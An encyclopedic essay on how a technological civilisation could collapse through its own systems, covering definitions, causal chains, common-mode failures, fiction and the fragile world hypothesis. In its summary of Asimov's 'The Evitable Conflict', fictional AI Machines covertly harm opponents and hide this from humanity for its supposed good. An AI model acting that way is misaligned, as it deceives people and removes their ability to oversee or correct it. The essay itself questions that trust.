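# How a Technological Civilisation Could Collapse by Its Own Doing

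## What the scenario claims, step by step

The self-inflicted collapse of a technological civilisation is a hypothetical catastrophe in which people, or machines they built, set off the breakdown of a society whose electricity, communications, food, water, transport and finance depend on one another. It may begin with a war, a cyberattack, a faulty software update or an error in an automated control system, whether by accident or through malice. In every version of the scenario, the damage spreads faster than people can contain it, the services that keep people alive stay down, and a great many people die.

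The scenario has no close historical precedent. Many societies have collapsed, but Baum (2018), in *Resilience to global catastrophe*, points out that none of them had tightly interconnected global networks, advanced science or a population of over seven billion, so they offer only some insight into a modern collapse. They also tended to fall over decades rather than years, according to the paper *The risk of climate ruin*. Judging the modern scenario therefore means assessing each part of it separately.

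### Collapse, and what falls short of it

Scholars do not agree on what a collapse is. Joseph Tainter's 1988 definition, the best known, is "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity here means roughly how unequal a society is and how many distinct social roles it contains. Jared Diamond's version adds a drastic fall in population. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) instead defines collapse as political fragmentation or state failure, together with a fast and enduring loss of capital and of the system's identity.

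In *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change* (2024), Steel, Belotti and colleagues object that a society can shed complexity or central control and be better off for it. Their best example comes from Tainter himself, who holds that the Byzantine Empire rejuvenated itself in the 7th century by slashing the size of its government. Yet on his definition, the empire seems to have collapsed at that moment. Steel and colleagues propose instead that a system collapses when it loses so much collective capacity that the result is a "pervasive and difficult-to-reverse loss of basic functionality". They compare this to a house that falls down. It no longer gives shelter, the damage reaches every room, and only rebuilding would put it right.

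Whether a real case counts as a collapse depends on the definition. Some researchers say that classic Maya society collapsed after about 800 CE, while others say that only a class of warring divine kings did. Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo say in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* that the answer depends on why the population shrank. Starvation, disease and war would point to a collapse, but migration towards better opportunities would not.

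A functional definition suits this subject because the question is whether people still get water and food. Collapse here means the lasting loss, across a large region or the world, of the services and institutions that keep most people alive. "Lasting" is vague. In a study of collapse and extinction on the Effective Altruism Forum, Luisa Rodriguez sets a more precise threshold, which is that approximately all of the world's critical systems produce little or nothing, all at once, for over six months. These systems include industrial agriculture, water, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government. The threshold is probably too strict for general use, since it would exclude a continent that had no food supplies or government for two years, but it helps avoid calling a brief disruption a collapse.

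Suppose the electricity grid fails across a region. If engineers restore it within two days, that is an outage, however much damage it does. If the repair takes two months and thousands die, but power, hospitals and local government then return, the region has recovered from a disaster. It is a collapse only if the services stay down and the survivors cannot soon restore them.

The death toll alone does not determine how a disaster is classed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, as catastrophic rather than existential because Europe recovered. It uses "catastrophic" for harm that reaches about 10% of the world's population. Kemp and colleagues define global catastrophic risk by the loss of 25% of the population and severe disruption of critical systems such as food. They concede that such cut-offs are partly arbitrary.

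Permanent collapse, a stronger claim still, means that neither the survivors nor their descendants can ever regain the capacity for a viable civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) caution in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failure to recover by some date does not prove permanence, because a claim of permanence needs a reason why recovery would remain out of reach. Extinction means that no human being is left alive. Collapse, even if permanent, does not imply extinction and falls far short of it. Rodriguez puts the smallest population that could repopulate the Earth at between 100 and 1,000 people.

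### What makes a breakdown self-inflicted

A self-inflicted disruption is a breakdown set off, by accident or on purpose, by humans or by machines they built. An asteroid strike, by contrast, is natural, and so is a solar storm, in which charged particles and magnetic disturbances from the Sun reach the Earth and can damage power grids. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2023) counts both near-Earth objects and space weather among the natural risks that could be large.

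The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) draws a similar line. Its *Definition* of a hazard distinguishes natural hazards from anthropogenic ones, which arise entirely or predominantly from human activities and choices, and recognises a third, "socionatural" class for mixtures of the two. It leaves out armed conflict, which falls under international humanitarian law. Self-inflicted disruption, by contrast, includes armed conflict, such as a war that wrecks the grid.

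Natural and human causes often mix. Kemp and colleagues give the example of a cyclone that destroys electrical equipment, leaving a population exposed to a deadly heat wave. The storm is natural, although human emissions may have strengthened it, and people die in the heat partly because their cooling depended on the grid. UN Women notes in a list of technological hazards that factory explosions and dam failures can also follow directly from a natural event. Baum relates the common view that a succession struggle, destruction by Akkadian forces and a catastrophic failure of the Nile together brought down Old Kingdom Egypt some 4,200 years ago.

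It helps to separate the trigger, the first event in a breakdown, from the conditions that let the breakdown spread. A solar storm is a natural trigger even if it hits a grid that its owners left unprotected, and a software fault is a human trigger even if a drought has already emptied the reservoirs. The conditions may matter more than the trigger. *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a book chapter on existential risk, argues against focusing on discrete causes, because catastrophe may grow out of vulnerabilities and interacting processes that look unremarkable individually. Research on natural triggers is therefore still relevant to the self-inflicted scenario, since repairing a failed grid is much the same problem whatever caused the failure.

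### The chain

Laid out in order, the scenario makes seven claims.

1. Fragility builds up. Firms and governments cut their slack, the spare stock, time, staff or capacity that absorbs a disturbance. Many organisations come to use the same software, supplier or model, a condition known as monoculture. On one view, the fragile world hypothesis, technological progress itself tends to push societies this way.
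2. A trigger occurs, by accident or by design.
3. The failure spreads. It can do so because of interdependence, where each of two systems needs the other in order to work, and because of tight coupling, where effects pass between parts too fast for people to step in.
4. The fallbacks fail. A fallback is the means of keeping a service going when its normal system is down, such as operating valves by hand. It may fail through deskilling: the staff have lost the ability because a machine now does the task.
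5. Basic services stay down. Engineers may, for instance, be unable to carry out a black start, the restarting of a power grid without electricity from outside it.
6. People die in large numbers, from thirst, hunger, disease, cold or violence.
7. Recovery fails. The survivors cannot rebuild the services, or cannot do so for a very long time.

Reliance on automation could make several steps in the scenario more likely, most clearly through monoculture, tight coupling and deskilling. Showing that it does would require evidence about each step.

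Real events need not follow this order. Sienicki and Sienicki note that stages can happen at the same time or be skipped, and that one consequential action could do enormous damage without a long period of spread. Later failures can also worsen earlier ones. If a power cut takes down the telephone network, crews repair the power lines more slowly, which keeps the telephones out for longer. Deaths can also come before the loss of services. Rodriguez starts her three case studies with the deaths of 50%, 90% and 99.99% of humanity, and then considers what would happen to the survivors.

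### Why each link needs its own evidence

Sienicki and Sienicki consider only catastrophes in which artificial intelligence plays a part, a narrower subject than the scenario as a whole. They trace a path from a hazardous process through large-scale spread, failed intervention and civilisation-wide catastrophe to failed recovery and a permanent loss. They write that "Each step requires its own evidence", by which they mean a separate empirical or theoretical argument for every transition on the path. Without those arguments, readers may mistake a story that moves easily from one event to the next for proof.

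Sienicki and Sienicki describe their conceptual preprint, dated October 2026, as a failure-mode analysis. It does not follow the engineering procedure that phrase usually means, Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, in which a team lists the ways each part of a machine can fail and scores each one for severity, frequency and ease of detection. The preprint assigns no scores and estimates no probability of extinction, so it cannot show whether a given link holds. Its rule does not depend on data, though, because proof that failures spread between networks is not proof that people could never rebuild afterwards.

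They also sort claims into observed mechanisms, plausible extrapolations and existential outcomes, according to how far each is from observation. In the present scenario, a power cut that stops a town's water supply is an observed mechanism. A national grid that stays dark for a year is an extrapolation, and a humanity that never again builds a grid is an existential outcome, which is speculative. The evidence is weaker for claims further from observation. Most towns recover from blackouts using crews, fuel and spare parts from places that still have power, but in a worldwide breakdown there may be no such places. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore warn that recovery rates from local incidents do not directly estimate the chance of recovery from a civilisation-scale one.

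Grey and Segerie state in a footnote that irrecoverable collapse, in which humanity either dies out or never rebuilds, has an "extremely low probability", and they cite Rodriguez for it. But Rodriguez asks only whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction, and she expressly sets aside the chance of indefinite technological stagnation. Her estimate, even if it is right, supports only the part of the claim about extinction.

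### Cascades and common-mode failures

Many things can fail together in two ways. In a cascade, one failure causes the next. For example, a power cut stops the electric pumps at a waterworks, the pressure falls, and the taps run dry. In a common-mode failure, several systems fail at the same time because they share a component or a flaw, and none of them causes the others to fail. For example, two hospitals in different cities install the same faulty update overnight, and the computers in both crash by morning.

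The way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a failure would still have happened without the earlier or neighbouring one. The pumps failed in a cascade, because they would have kept running if the power had stayed on, but each hospital would have crashed even if the other had never installed the update. News of many simultaneous failures is therefore weak evidence of a cascade. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise state that correlation alone does not demonstrate one.

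The remedies differ as well. Engineers try to stop a cascade by breaking the link between the two systems or delaying the second failure. They can give the waterworks a diesel generator, or build a tank on a hill that feeds the town by gravity for a day. Neither would have helped the hospitals, whose power never failed. The hospitals needed variety, such as software from another supplier, an update that reached one hospital a week before the other, or paper records that did not rely on the software. Pumps from a second manufacturer would not help the waterworks, because they would also need electricity.

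A spare protects against a common-mode failure only if it lacks the shared flaw. If each hospital had planned to send its patients to the other in an emergency, the plan would have looked sound but failed when it was needed. Sienicki and Sienicki extend this to safeguards in general. Safeguards that appear separate can fail together if they rely on the same communications, institutions or information, so counting them is less informative than checking what each depends on.

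Discussions of collapse tend to emphasise cascades, in which one failure causes the next. Steel and colleagues picture a house where one wall falls and brings down the beams, then the roof. A house can also collapse through a common-mode failure, in which several parts fail from the same cause. For example, if the builder used the same bad batch of concrete for every wall, they might all crack in the same frost. The two types of failure can combine. A bad update might disable the control rooms of several power companies at once, and the resulting blackout might then stop the water pumps.

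### How a chain multiplies

Some invented numbers show what a long chain does to a probability. Take five of the links: a trigger occurs, the failure spreads, the fallbacks fail, services stay down and recovery fails. Give each a 50% chance, on the condition that all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole chain is then

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03125,

or about 3%. Every step was as likely as a coin landing heads, and the complete story is a 1-in-32 shot. Added detail makes a scenario more vivid and, at the same time, less probable.

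Multiplying the probabilities of the links is always valid when each one is estimated assuming the earlier links have happened. People more often estimate each link on its own and multiply the results, which is correct only if the links are independent, meaning that one happening does not change the chance of another. The links in this scenario are probably not independent.

Suppose a country's safeguards are equally likely to be strong or weak, and nobody knows which. If they are weak, because the grid, the telephones and the emergency control rooms all run through one network, each of the five links has a 90% chance of happening. If they are strong, each has a 10% chance. Any single link, considered alone, still has a 50% chance. But the whole chain has a 59% chance if the safeguards are weak and almost none if they are strong, which averages to about 30%, nearly ten times the earlier figure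 of 3%.

Dependence between the links can also lower the risk. If the first failure alerts every operator, and the alert cuts the probability of each of the four later links to 20%, the chance of the full chain drops to 0.08%. So a small product isn't reassuring until someone has shown that the links lack a common cause. If the product is frighteningly large, the calculation may have ignored how people react.

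The same problem arises at the end of the scenario. Rodriguez imagines 8 million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000, and supposes that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all 800 die out is about 1 in 3,000. She warns that any correlation between the groups would make this an underestimate. In the extreme case, where a single cause decides the fate of all the groups together, the chance would be 99%. But she thinks scattered survivors would be close to independent, because a drought that kills the groups in one region would not affect those elsewhere.

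## The scenario in fiction

Fiction writers described self-inflicted catastrophes before power grids existed. According to Beard and Torres's history of existential risk research, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (2024), the first novel to mention a technological accident that destroys the world may be Jules Verne's *Five Weeks in a Balloon* (1863). One of Verne's characters imagines that an enormous boiler will one day burst and destroy the Earth.

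Verne supplies little more than a trigger for the collapse. Later authors worked out what people depend on, what breaks, who or what breaks it, and why nobody can repair it. Their answers differ a good deal because each author puts the weakness in a different place.

### The machine that nobody can mend

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) is one of the earliest fictional accounts of such a collapse and the fullest in explaining its causes. Humanity lives underground, each person alone in a small hexagonal room. A worldwide apparatus, the Machine, supplies air, light, food, medicine, music and conversation at the press of a button, powered from a central station in France. Vashti, the main character, lectures on music to people who never leave their rooms. Her son Kuno wants to see the stars from the surface of the Earth, which shocks her.

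People lose the ability to do without the Machine long before it fails. On an airship journey, a passenger drops his copy of the Book of the Machine, the operating manual that everyone owns. At home, the floor would have lifted it back to him, but the gangway floor can't, and he feels the muscles of his arm instead of picking the book up. This society treats strength as a fault and kills infants who seem likely to grow too strong. Later the authorities abolish the respirators that people need to visit the surface. A few lecturers complain, then find that they can compile a lecture on the sea from existing ones. The story depicts deskilling followed by the removal of a fallback, though only measurement can show how far automation erodes skills in real workplaces.

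In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", no one alive understands the whole Machine. Those who once did are long dead. They left full directions, and their successors are competent, but each has mastered only a part, and the better a man knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's.

The trouble begins when Vashti hears gasping sighs in her favourite symphonies. She complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which oversees the automatic repair system and promises a prompt repair. When she threatens to go to the Central Committee instead, she learns that complaints reach it only through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. She asks whether other people have complained, and the committee refuses to answer. Each user knows about one or two faults, so only the committee, which receives all the complaints, could conclude that the whole Machine was failing. The committee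 is also responsible for the repairs that aren't happening.

Users then adapt to each defect. Vashti comes to hear the sighs as part of the melody, and people grow used to mouldy artificial fruit and stinking bathwater. As they adapt, they stop making complaints that could have served as warnings. Protest becomes widespread only when the beds stop appearing, because nobody can get used to going without sleep. The narrator dates the collapse of humanity from that day. The committee now admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair, which calms everyone. A famous lecturer proposes that the Apparatus has served people so well that it deserves their patience while it recovers.

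The Machine does not recover, because nobody outside it knows how to mend it. As the air and light grow worse, some people suggest that the inhabitants of Sumatra study the central power station, on the other side of the world. Then the communication system fails everywhere at once. Crowds fight on the railway platforms, shouting for respirators and trying to summon trains that cannot come. Vashti's door still opens, because it turns on a simple hinge not connected to the power station, and she takes this as a sign that the Machine is working again.

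The Machine fails through wear that goes unrepaired. The failure has no obvious trigger, and nobody attacks the Machine, although the crowd at first suspects a saboteur. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* argues that catastrophe can grow out of unremarkable vulnerabilities, and the story closely matches that argument. Forster never explains why the Mending Apparatus starts to decay. It had worked very well some years earlier, when it closed the gap Kuno had made in climbing out through a ventilation shaft and dragged him back underground the same night.

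In *Man is the Measure*, Jonsson (2012) disputes Forster's moral. Forster's narrator blames adaptation itself and describes technology as a garment that people could once take off. Jonsson replies that they never could, because humans have depended on tools at least since they learned to control fire. Even Robinson Crusoe fetched supplies from his wrecked ship. On her reading, the society dies because it adapted to one narrow and unreliable niche and closed off all the others.

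The plot supports Jonsson's reading. Kuno trains his muscles, climbs to the surface and reports meeting people who live there, so an alternative to the Machine existed and at least one person could reach it. Rules and habits doomed the rest by keeping them from trying. A society with just as much machinery could have had different rules, which makes Jonsson's lesson more useful than Forster's. Because people survive on the surface, the story ends in collapse rather than extinction.

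### No power, and no one left who can restore it

Forster's Machine declines gradually, but in René Barjavel's *Ravage* (1943), published in English as *Ashes, Ashes*, electricity disappears in an instant. The novel is set in the Paris of 2052, a city of 25 million people. *Apocalypse écologique dans le roman du XXe siècle* (Pagacz, 2012) describes factories there that can produce any kind of meat or plant without help from nature, while the land between the cities has gone wild. Then the power fails everywhere, apparently for good. Jérôme Seita, a character who has always had subordinates and appliances to meet his needs, experiences their loss as the amputation of a thousand limbs.

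In Barjavel's novel, electricity itself ceases to exist, which makes the blackout more thorough than any real one. When a real grid fails, hospitals can still run diesel generators and engineers can attempt a black start. In the novel, there is no fault to find and no electrical backup can work. This lets the book explore what would happen to a city that could do nothing without electricity. It has no bearing on whether engineers could restore a failed grid, since Barjavel rules that out in advance.

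The disaster may not count as self-inflicted. The SF Encyclopedia's *Barjavel, René* attributes the loss of electricity to a volatile Sun, which would make the trigger natural, even though people had made their civilisation fragile.

In Walter M. Miller's *A Canticle for Leibowitz* (1959), people cause the disaster and then prevent recovery. A nuclear war destroys the world's cities. The survivors blame educated people for the weapons and, in a movement called the Simplification, kill scientists and teachers and burn books. Isaac Leibowitz, an engineer turned monk, founds a religious order to hide and copy surviving texts, and a mob kills him for it.

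The monks preserve the documents but no longer understand them. About six centuries after the war, one monk spends years making an illuminated copy of a circuit diagram that he cannot read. Several more centuries pass before another monk builds a working electric lamp. By the last part of the novel, humanity has regained nuclear weapons and uses them again.

Miller's mechanism belongs at the end of the chain, where recovery fails or takes a very long time. He distinguishes the survival of a text from the survival of the skill to use it, since a blueprint is of little help to someone who doesn't know the trade. The plot also needs almost all the surviving groups to turn against learning. If a single valley with a good library and a few engineers had stayed calm, recovery might have come much sooner. Rodriguez expects scattered groups of survivors to meet largely independent fates, whereas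 Miller gives them all the same rage. Shared blame for the war could make the groups react alike, but the novel assumes that they would, and a historian would want to see real cases.

### Systems that do their job too well

The machines in Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955) will not stop, which is the reverse of the problem in Forster's story. During a world war, engineers set up a network of protected automatic factories to make and deliver food and consumer goods. Five years later the factories still supply the survivors, who have lost all control over them. The survivors want to run production themselves before the network uses up the Earth's resources.

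They begin by trying to get its attention. When they destroy a delivery, the truck unloads an identical replacement. When they pretend to be disgusted by the milk, they receive a checklist for complaints. They write in the blank space that the product is "thoroughly pizzled", a nonsense phrase that fits no category, and a humanoid machine comes to collect information. It can speak but has no grasp of concepts, and they cannot persuade it to shut the network down. Finally, they trick neighbouring factories into fighting over scarce raw materials. In the ruins of one factory, they discover that it has been launching metal seeds, each of which can grow into a miniature factory.

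In this story, the automation is the fallback. It worked as its builders intended when human industry failed, and it probably kept people alive. The builders' mistake was to leave the survivors no way to take back control. Forster and Dick both give their characters a complaints procedure that fails. Vashti's committee can understand her complaint but has no means of fixing the problem, whereas Dick's network has ample capacity to act but can't interpret the request. The story's most doubtful assumption is that machines could mine, build and replicate for years without human maintenance and avoid the decay that ruins Forster's Machine.

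In *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), Vernor Vinge describes how gradual optimisation can break down a civilisation without a war or blunder. The novel follows interstellar traders who have watched many civilisations rise and fall. One of the richest, Namqem, depends on automation spread throughout its solar system. Its government avoids corruption and leaves most planning to private enterprise. Over decades, it responds to reasonable pressure to use resources more efficiently, and each improvement removes a little slack. Eventually the system is so finely adjusted that ordinary failures begin to spread, and the complexity that made Namqem rich makes it very hard to stabilise.

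An invented example shows why sensible people might do this. Suppose that a shock large enough to need the full emergency reserve has a 1% chance of happening in any year. An official who halves the reserve and stays in office for ten years has about a 90% chance of leaving with a record of savings and no such shock, and the successors of those who do will probably copy them. Vinge's account is a hypothesis, and only evidence from real economies can show whether they lose their slack in this way. In his plot, trading fleets from other stars come to Namqem's aid, but Earth would have no such outside help in a worldwide collapse.

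### A deliberate blackout

Marc Elsberg's thriller *Blackout* (2012) stays closest to existing technology. Saboteurs break into the networks of smart electricity meters in Italy and Sweden and send a command that disconnects customers. Demand for power suddenly drops below supply, and power stations shut down to prevent damage. The failure spreads across the European grid in midwinter. Piero Manzano, an Italian programmer and former hacker, finds the suspicious code on his own meter and struggles to make the authorities listen.

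The attack combines the two kinds of joint failure. The meters fail together because they all accept the same false command, a common-mode failure made possible by monoculture. The power stations fail in a cascade, because each loss makes the grid harder for the others to balance. Elsberg also gives an unusually good reason why nobody can restore the power quickly. The saboteurs have tampered with control software in the power stations, so although skilled staff are present and willing to work, they act on false readings from their own plants.

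Water, food, fuel and hospital care fail over the following days, and many people die. The power comes back after about two weeks, so by the definition used here, *Blackout* describes a disaster but not a collapse. Its breakdown is the only one of these in which the victims repair the failed system themselves. The plot depends on a small group secretly preparing several different attacks and succeeding at all of them. Real attackers have also cut off electricity, but for far fewer people and much less time.

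### Asimov's safe economy

Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is set in 2052, like *Ravage*, and its characters depend on machines at least as heavily. Four supercomputers, called the Machines, each run the economy of one region of the Earth. Lately they have been making small errors that waste resources and damage certain businesses. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, suspects that members of the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, are disobeying the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them, and he proposes to suppress the movement.

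Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells him that the errors are deliberate. The law built into every robot forbids it to harm a human being, and the Machines have extended that law to humanity as a whole. They judge that people need them for peace and prosperity, so they harm a few opponents slightly, just enough to remove those people's influence, and keep quiet about it to avoid resistance. Calvin thinks this is for the best, because economic forces that nobody understood had always controlled humanity's future, and she believes the Machines at least wish people well.

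This ending is happy only if the Machines have the right goal and keep it as they reinterpret it. They need data good enough to identify who is disobeying them, so that they can correct for the disobedience in their next calculation. All four Machines must agree with one another. Their hardware must never wear out, since nobody in the story seems to keep a fallback. People have to take all this on trust, because earlier machines helped design these ones and no human mathematician can check the result.

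Forster's and Asimov's societies both depend totally on centrally controlled machinery that no human understands as a whole. Asimov's Machines differ in being reliable and purposeful, which he assumes from the start. He does give a plausible reason why automation might prevent some disasters, since a system that monitors the whole economy could correct a shortage before it became a famine. Anyone who uses Forster to argue that dependence leads to collapse has to explain, with reasons from outside the stories, why Asimov's arrangement would fail.

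### What stories can show about risk

Both plots begin with a minor fault in a trusted system. The spoiled music in Forster's story is an early sign of decay, while the wasted resources in Asimov's are evidence of hidden competence. A character who knew only about the fault could not tell which world she lived in. The reader learns this from the author, but an engineer with a real fault has to inspect the machine to find out what it means.

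A good story can show that a chain of events is coherent, make a mechanism easy to understand and remember, and suggest questions about real systems. After reading Forster, for example, an inspector might ask a water company who repairs its monitoring equipment and whether anyone counts small complaints. But a story doesn't establish how probable its scenario is, and the details a novelist adds to make the scenario convincing also make it less likely.

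Speculative fiction is also biased. Beard and Torres observe that it favours engaging catastrophes over the most realistic ones. They borrow the term "good-story bias" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warns that it can make a boring scenario seem too far-fetched to take seriously. Forster's story would be boring if a technician replaced a worn part in the Mending Apparatus and the music improved. Repairs like this may be by far the most common outcome of a fault, but they rarely make a plot. The bias can also hide dull dangers. Vinge's shrinking margins take centuries and have no villain, whereas most thrillers, like Elsberg's, have a villain and a fast-moving disaster.

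Novelists also choose their endings for reasons unrelated to risk. The survivors in Barjavel's novel walk to Provence and found a society without technology. Pagacz argues that the novel presents the destruction of Paris as a necessary and positive deliverance, and the SF Encyclopedia finds the same attitude to the end of Western civilisation in most of Barjavel's work. Rabinovich-Berkman (2021), in *Ravage, de Barjavel*, notes that Barjavel wrote the book in 1942, when the Vichy leader Marshal Pétain was building his "new state", and asks how the book and that state are related. The regime praised rural life and traditional authority, and Barjavel's new society is a farming community under a patriarch. Whatever the answer, the community's success in the novel is poor evidence that real survivors could live that way.

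Stories may still affect what people expect. *Ravage* is widely taught in French schools, according to the SF Encyclopedia. *Néoruralité catastrophiste, littérature post-apocalyptique et imaginaire de l'effondrement* (2025) compares *Ravage* and three other French novels with the ideas of people who have moved to the countryside because they expect a collapse, and finds closely similar themes. This doesn't show that the novels caused the beliefs. These people may have read the novels at school, but the novels and the beliefs could equally draw on much older religious ideas about the end of the world.

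Beard and Torres report that early exposure to speculative fiction strongly influenced many scholars of existential risk. If so, when a novel and an academic scenario describe the same collapse, the scholar may have taken the idea from the novel, so the two are not independent evidence for it.

Better evidence of an effect comes from film. In *Does Tomorrow Ever Come?* (2006), Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned British cinema-goers about *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film in which climate change brings on a sudden ice age. After seeing it, people were more worried about climate change but less inclined to believe that it would cause extreme events, and they had trouble separating the science from the drama. So a disaster story can raise concern about a danger while making its worst effects seem less credible. The study measured reactions soon after one film, so it doesn't show how long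 they last or whether a story about a power cut would have the same effect.

The closest good research on panic deals with news reports. In *Metaphors Matter* (2006), Kathleen Tierney, Christine Bevc and Erica Kuligowski examine coverage of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. They argue that exaggerated reports of looting and violence strengthened a false belief that disaster victims turn lawless, and that officials then put law enforcement ahead of saving lives. Similar crowds are common in fiction, including those on Forster's railway platforms and in Barjavel's Paris. Officials who expect such crowds after a real breakdown may send police to places where people need water.

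## Why technological societies become fragile

Vernor Vinge's Namqem loses its slack through decades of sensible improvements. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risk, argues that something similar could happen to any society that keeps inventing. A system is fragile if a modest disturbance can stop it working. Manheim proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will grow until "the possibility of a shock sufficient for complete collapse approaches certainty".

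The word "indefinitely" matters here because even a small, constant yearly risk becomes a near-certainty over a long enough period. If a shock severe enough to cause collapse had a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one in 5,000 years would be over 99%, even if society became no more fragile. The distinctive part of Manheim's hypothesis is that progress itself raises the yearly risk.

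### Collapse without a black ball

Manheim's paper adds to an earlier hypothesis by Bostrom. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, but it cannot uninvent a technology once it has drawn it.

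Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every dangerous individual, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output for over a decade.

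He describes four ways this could happen. A weapon of mass destruction might become easy for a small group to make. A new technology might give an advantage to whichever great power attacks first. Millions of people might each have a reason to do slight damage that adds up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming. Or a technology that everyone thought worth using might have a hidden danger.

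Manheim adds a fifth type of vulnerability to Bostrom's four. He argues that beneficial or moderately harmful technologies, the white and grey balls in Bostrom's urn, could bring down a civilisation on their own if they accumulate into systems that depend on one another. He replaces the urn with a robot that searches a landscape for rewards and digs so carelessly that the ground caves in.

Manheim compares this to Bostrom's global warming case. In both, many people make small, reasonable choices and everyone bears the result. But lost slack may have no visible effect until a shock arrives, whereas emissions warm the planet whether or not anything else goes wrong.

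The remedies also differ. Bostrom argues that a general ability to protect a vulnerable world would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance. Manheim agrees about governance, but policing would do little against fragility, because people can create it without intending harm, for example by closing a spare warehouse. Manheim would rather governments and funders invest in technologies that make systems more resilient.

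### A system that needs every part

Manheim's main illustration is a farm. The traditional family farm needed a family to run it, a blacksmith to make ploughs and horseshoes, and animals to pull the ploughs. Losing any one of these would eventually have stopped the work, but the farmer could often borrow from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, computer chips and the factories that make them, an internet connection, and software on distant servers. If the servers went down, a corn farm might be unable to irrigate, and a dairy farm might lose its records of what feed it had and needed to order.

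Manheim thinks the danger is probably not critical yet. He may also make the old farm look too safe, since a drought or a cattle disease could ruin a whole district and leave the neighbours with nothing to lend. The example shows that farms depend on more things than they used to, but not that they fail more often.

He uses a simple formula to show why dependencies matter. Take a system that needs all of its N parts, and suppose that part *i* fails in a given year with probability Fᵢ, independently of the others. The system survives only if every part survives, so its chance of surviving is (1 − F₁) × (1 − F₂) × … × (1 − F_N). Its chance of failing is therefore

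1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ),

where ∏ means "multiply together for all the parts". With 100 parts that each have a 1% chance of failing, this gives

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Each part fails about once a century, yet the system fails in most years.

Now give every part a backup that also has a 1% chance of failing, independently. The system loses a function only if the part and its backup both fail, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The chance that this happens to at least one of the 100 pairs is

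1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01.

Doubling the number of parts has cut the risk from 63% to about 1%. So the danger comes from parts that have no substitute, rather than from complexity in the sense of simply having many parts.

The formula does not include a part's price, which can mislead people who decide where to keep spares. *Factories Fail in Search for Supply Chain Risks* (SupplyChainBrain, 2014) describes an analysis by supply-chain researcher David Simchi-Levi and Ford executives, which found that some of the cheapest parts could cause the costliest disruptions. Carmakers often had large stocks and alternative suppliers for expensive parts, but not for valves costing a few dollars or O-rings costing a few cents.

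The formula's most important simplification is its assumption that failures are independent. If one in ten of a part's failures comes from a flaw that also disables its backup, the system's chance of failing rises from 1% to about 10%, and adding more identical backups loses most of its benefit.

Although a shared cause of failure makes backups less useful, it can make a system without backups fail less often. Suppose a system needs all 100 of its parts, and each part fails in 1% of years. If the parts fail independently, the system fails in 63% of years. If they only ever fail all together, it fails in 1% of years, but each failure is worse because the repair crew faces 100 broken parts at once.

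The formula also treats the reliability of each part as fixed, although engineers improve it. A system of 1,000 parts that each have a 0.05% chance of failing has a 39% chance of failure, which is lower than that of the original system of 100. The formula also doesn't distinguish between a failure that lasts an hour and one that lasts a year, or allow for a farmer who loses satellite positioning but can still drive the tractor less accurately. Percolation models, which trace how failures spread through linked networks, address some of these gaps.

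### Who pays for slack

Nothing in the formula implies that fragility must grow. For that, Manheim relies on three assumptions, and he accepts that his hypothesis fails if any of them is false:

- New technology continues to trade resilience for efficiency in at least one critical system, such as agriculture, communication or transport.
- Economic growth continues to absorb people's effort, so society never becomes rich enough to afford backups for everything.
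- Fragility is hard to identify, so at least some failures come as a surprise.

There are reasons to doubt each one. Manheim points out that some distributed computing is more efficient and more robust than what it replaced. He also describes a future, proposed by Eric Drexler, in which resources outgrow demand and leave plenty for robustness, though fierce competition might use up the surplus. And if engineers got much better at finding weak points, they could protect just those points, which would take fewer resources than making everything resilient.

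The assumption that societies will keep choosing efficiency over resilience has the best argument, which comes from economics. Manheim calls systemic resilience a public good, meaning that it benefits people whether or not they paid for it. Too few people pay for such goods.

Suppose a factory has a 1% chance each year of a long shutdown, which would cost its owner £20 million and other businesses £180 million. A standby production line would remove the risk for £500,000 a year. The line would save the owner an average of only £200,000 a year, so it is reasonable for the owner not to build it. But it would save the owner and the other businesses combined an average of £2 million a year, four times its cost. Manheim adds that the most a firm can lose is its own existence, however much damage its failure does to others.

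The other businesses could offer to share the cost, and large customers sometimes demand a second source from their suppliers. But this works only if they know they depend on the factory, and they may never have heard of a firm three steps back in the supply chain.

Firms may also neglect losses that they would bear themselves. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* describes research in which managers tended to ignore unlikely events or distrust estimates of them, and most firms did little to prepare for rare, severe disruptions. Better information could correct that mistake, but it wouldn't change the decision of the factory owner in the example, who has made no mistake and would need a subsidy or a legal requirement to act differently. The same paper uses a model to find hidden weak points in Ford's supply chain, which is some evidence against the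 assumption that fragility is hard to identify.

### From fragile systems to collapse

A fragile system can break often without causing a collapse, as long as people can repair it or do without it. Manheim therefore sets out three further preconditions for collapse.

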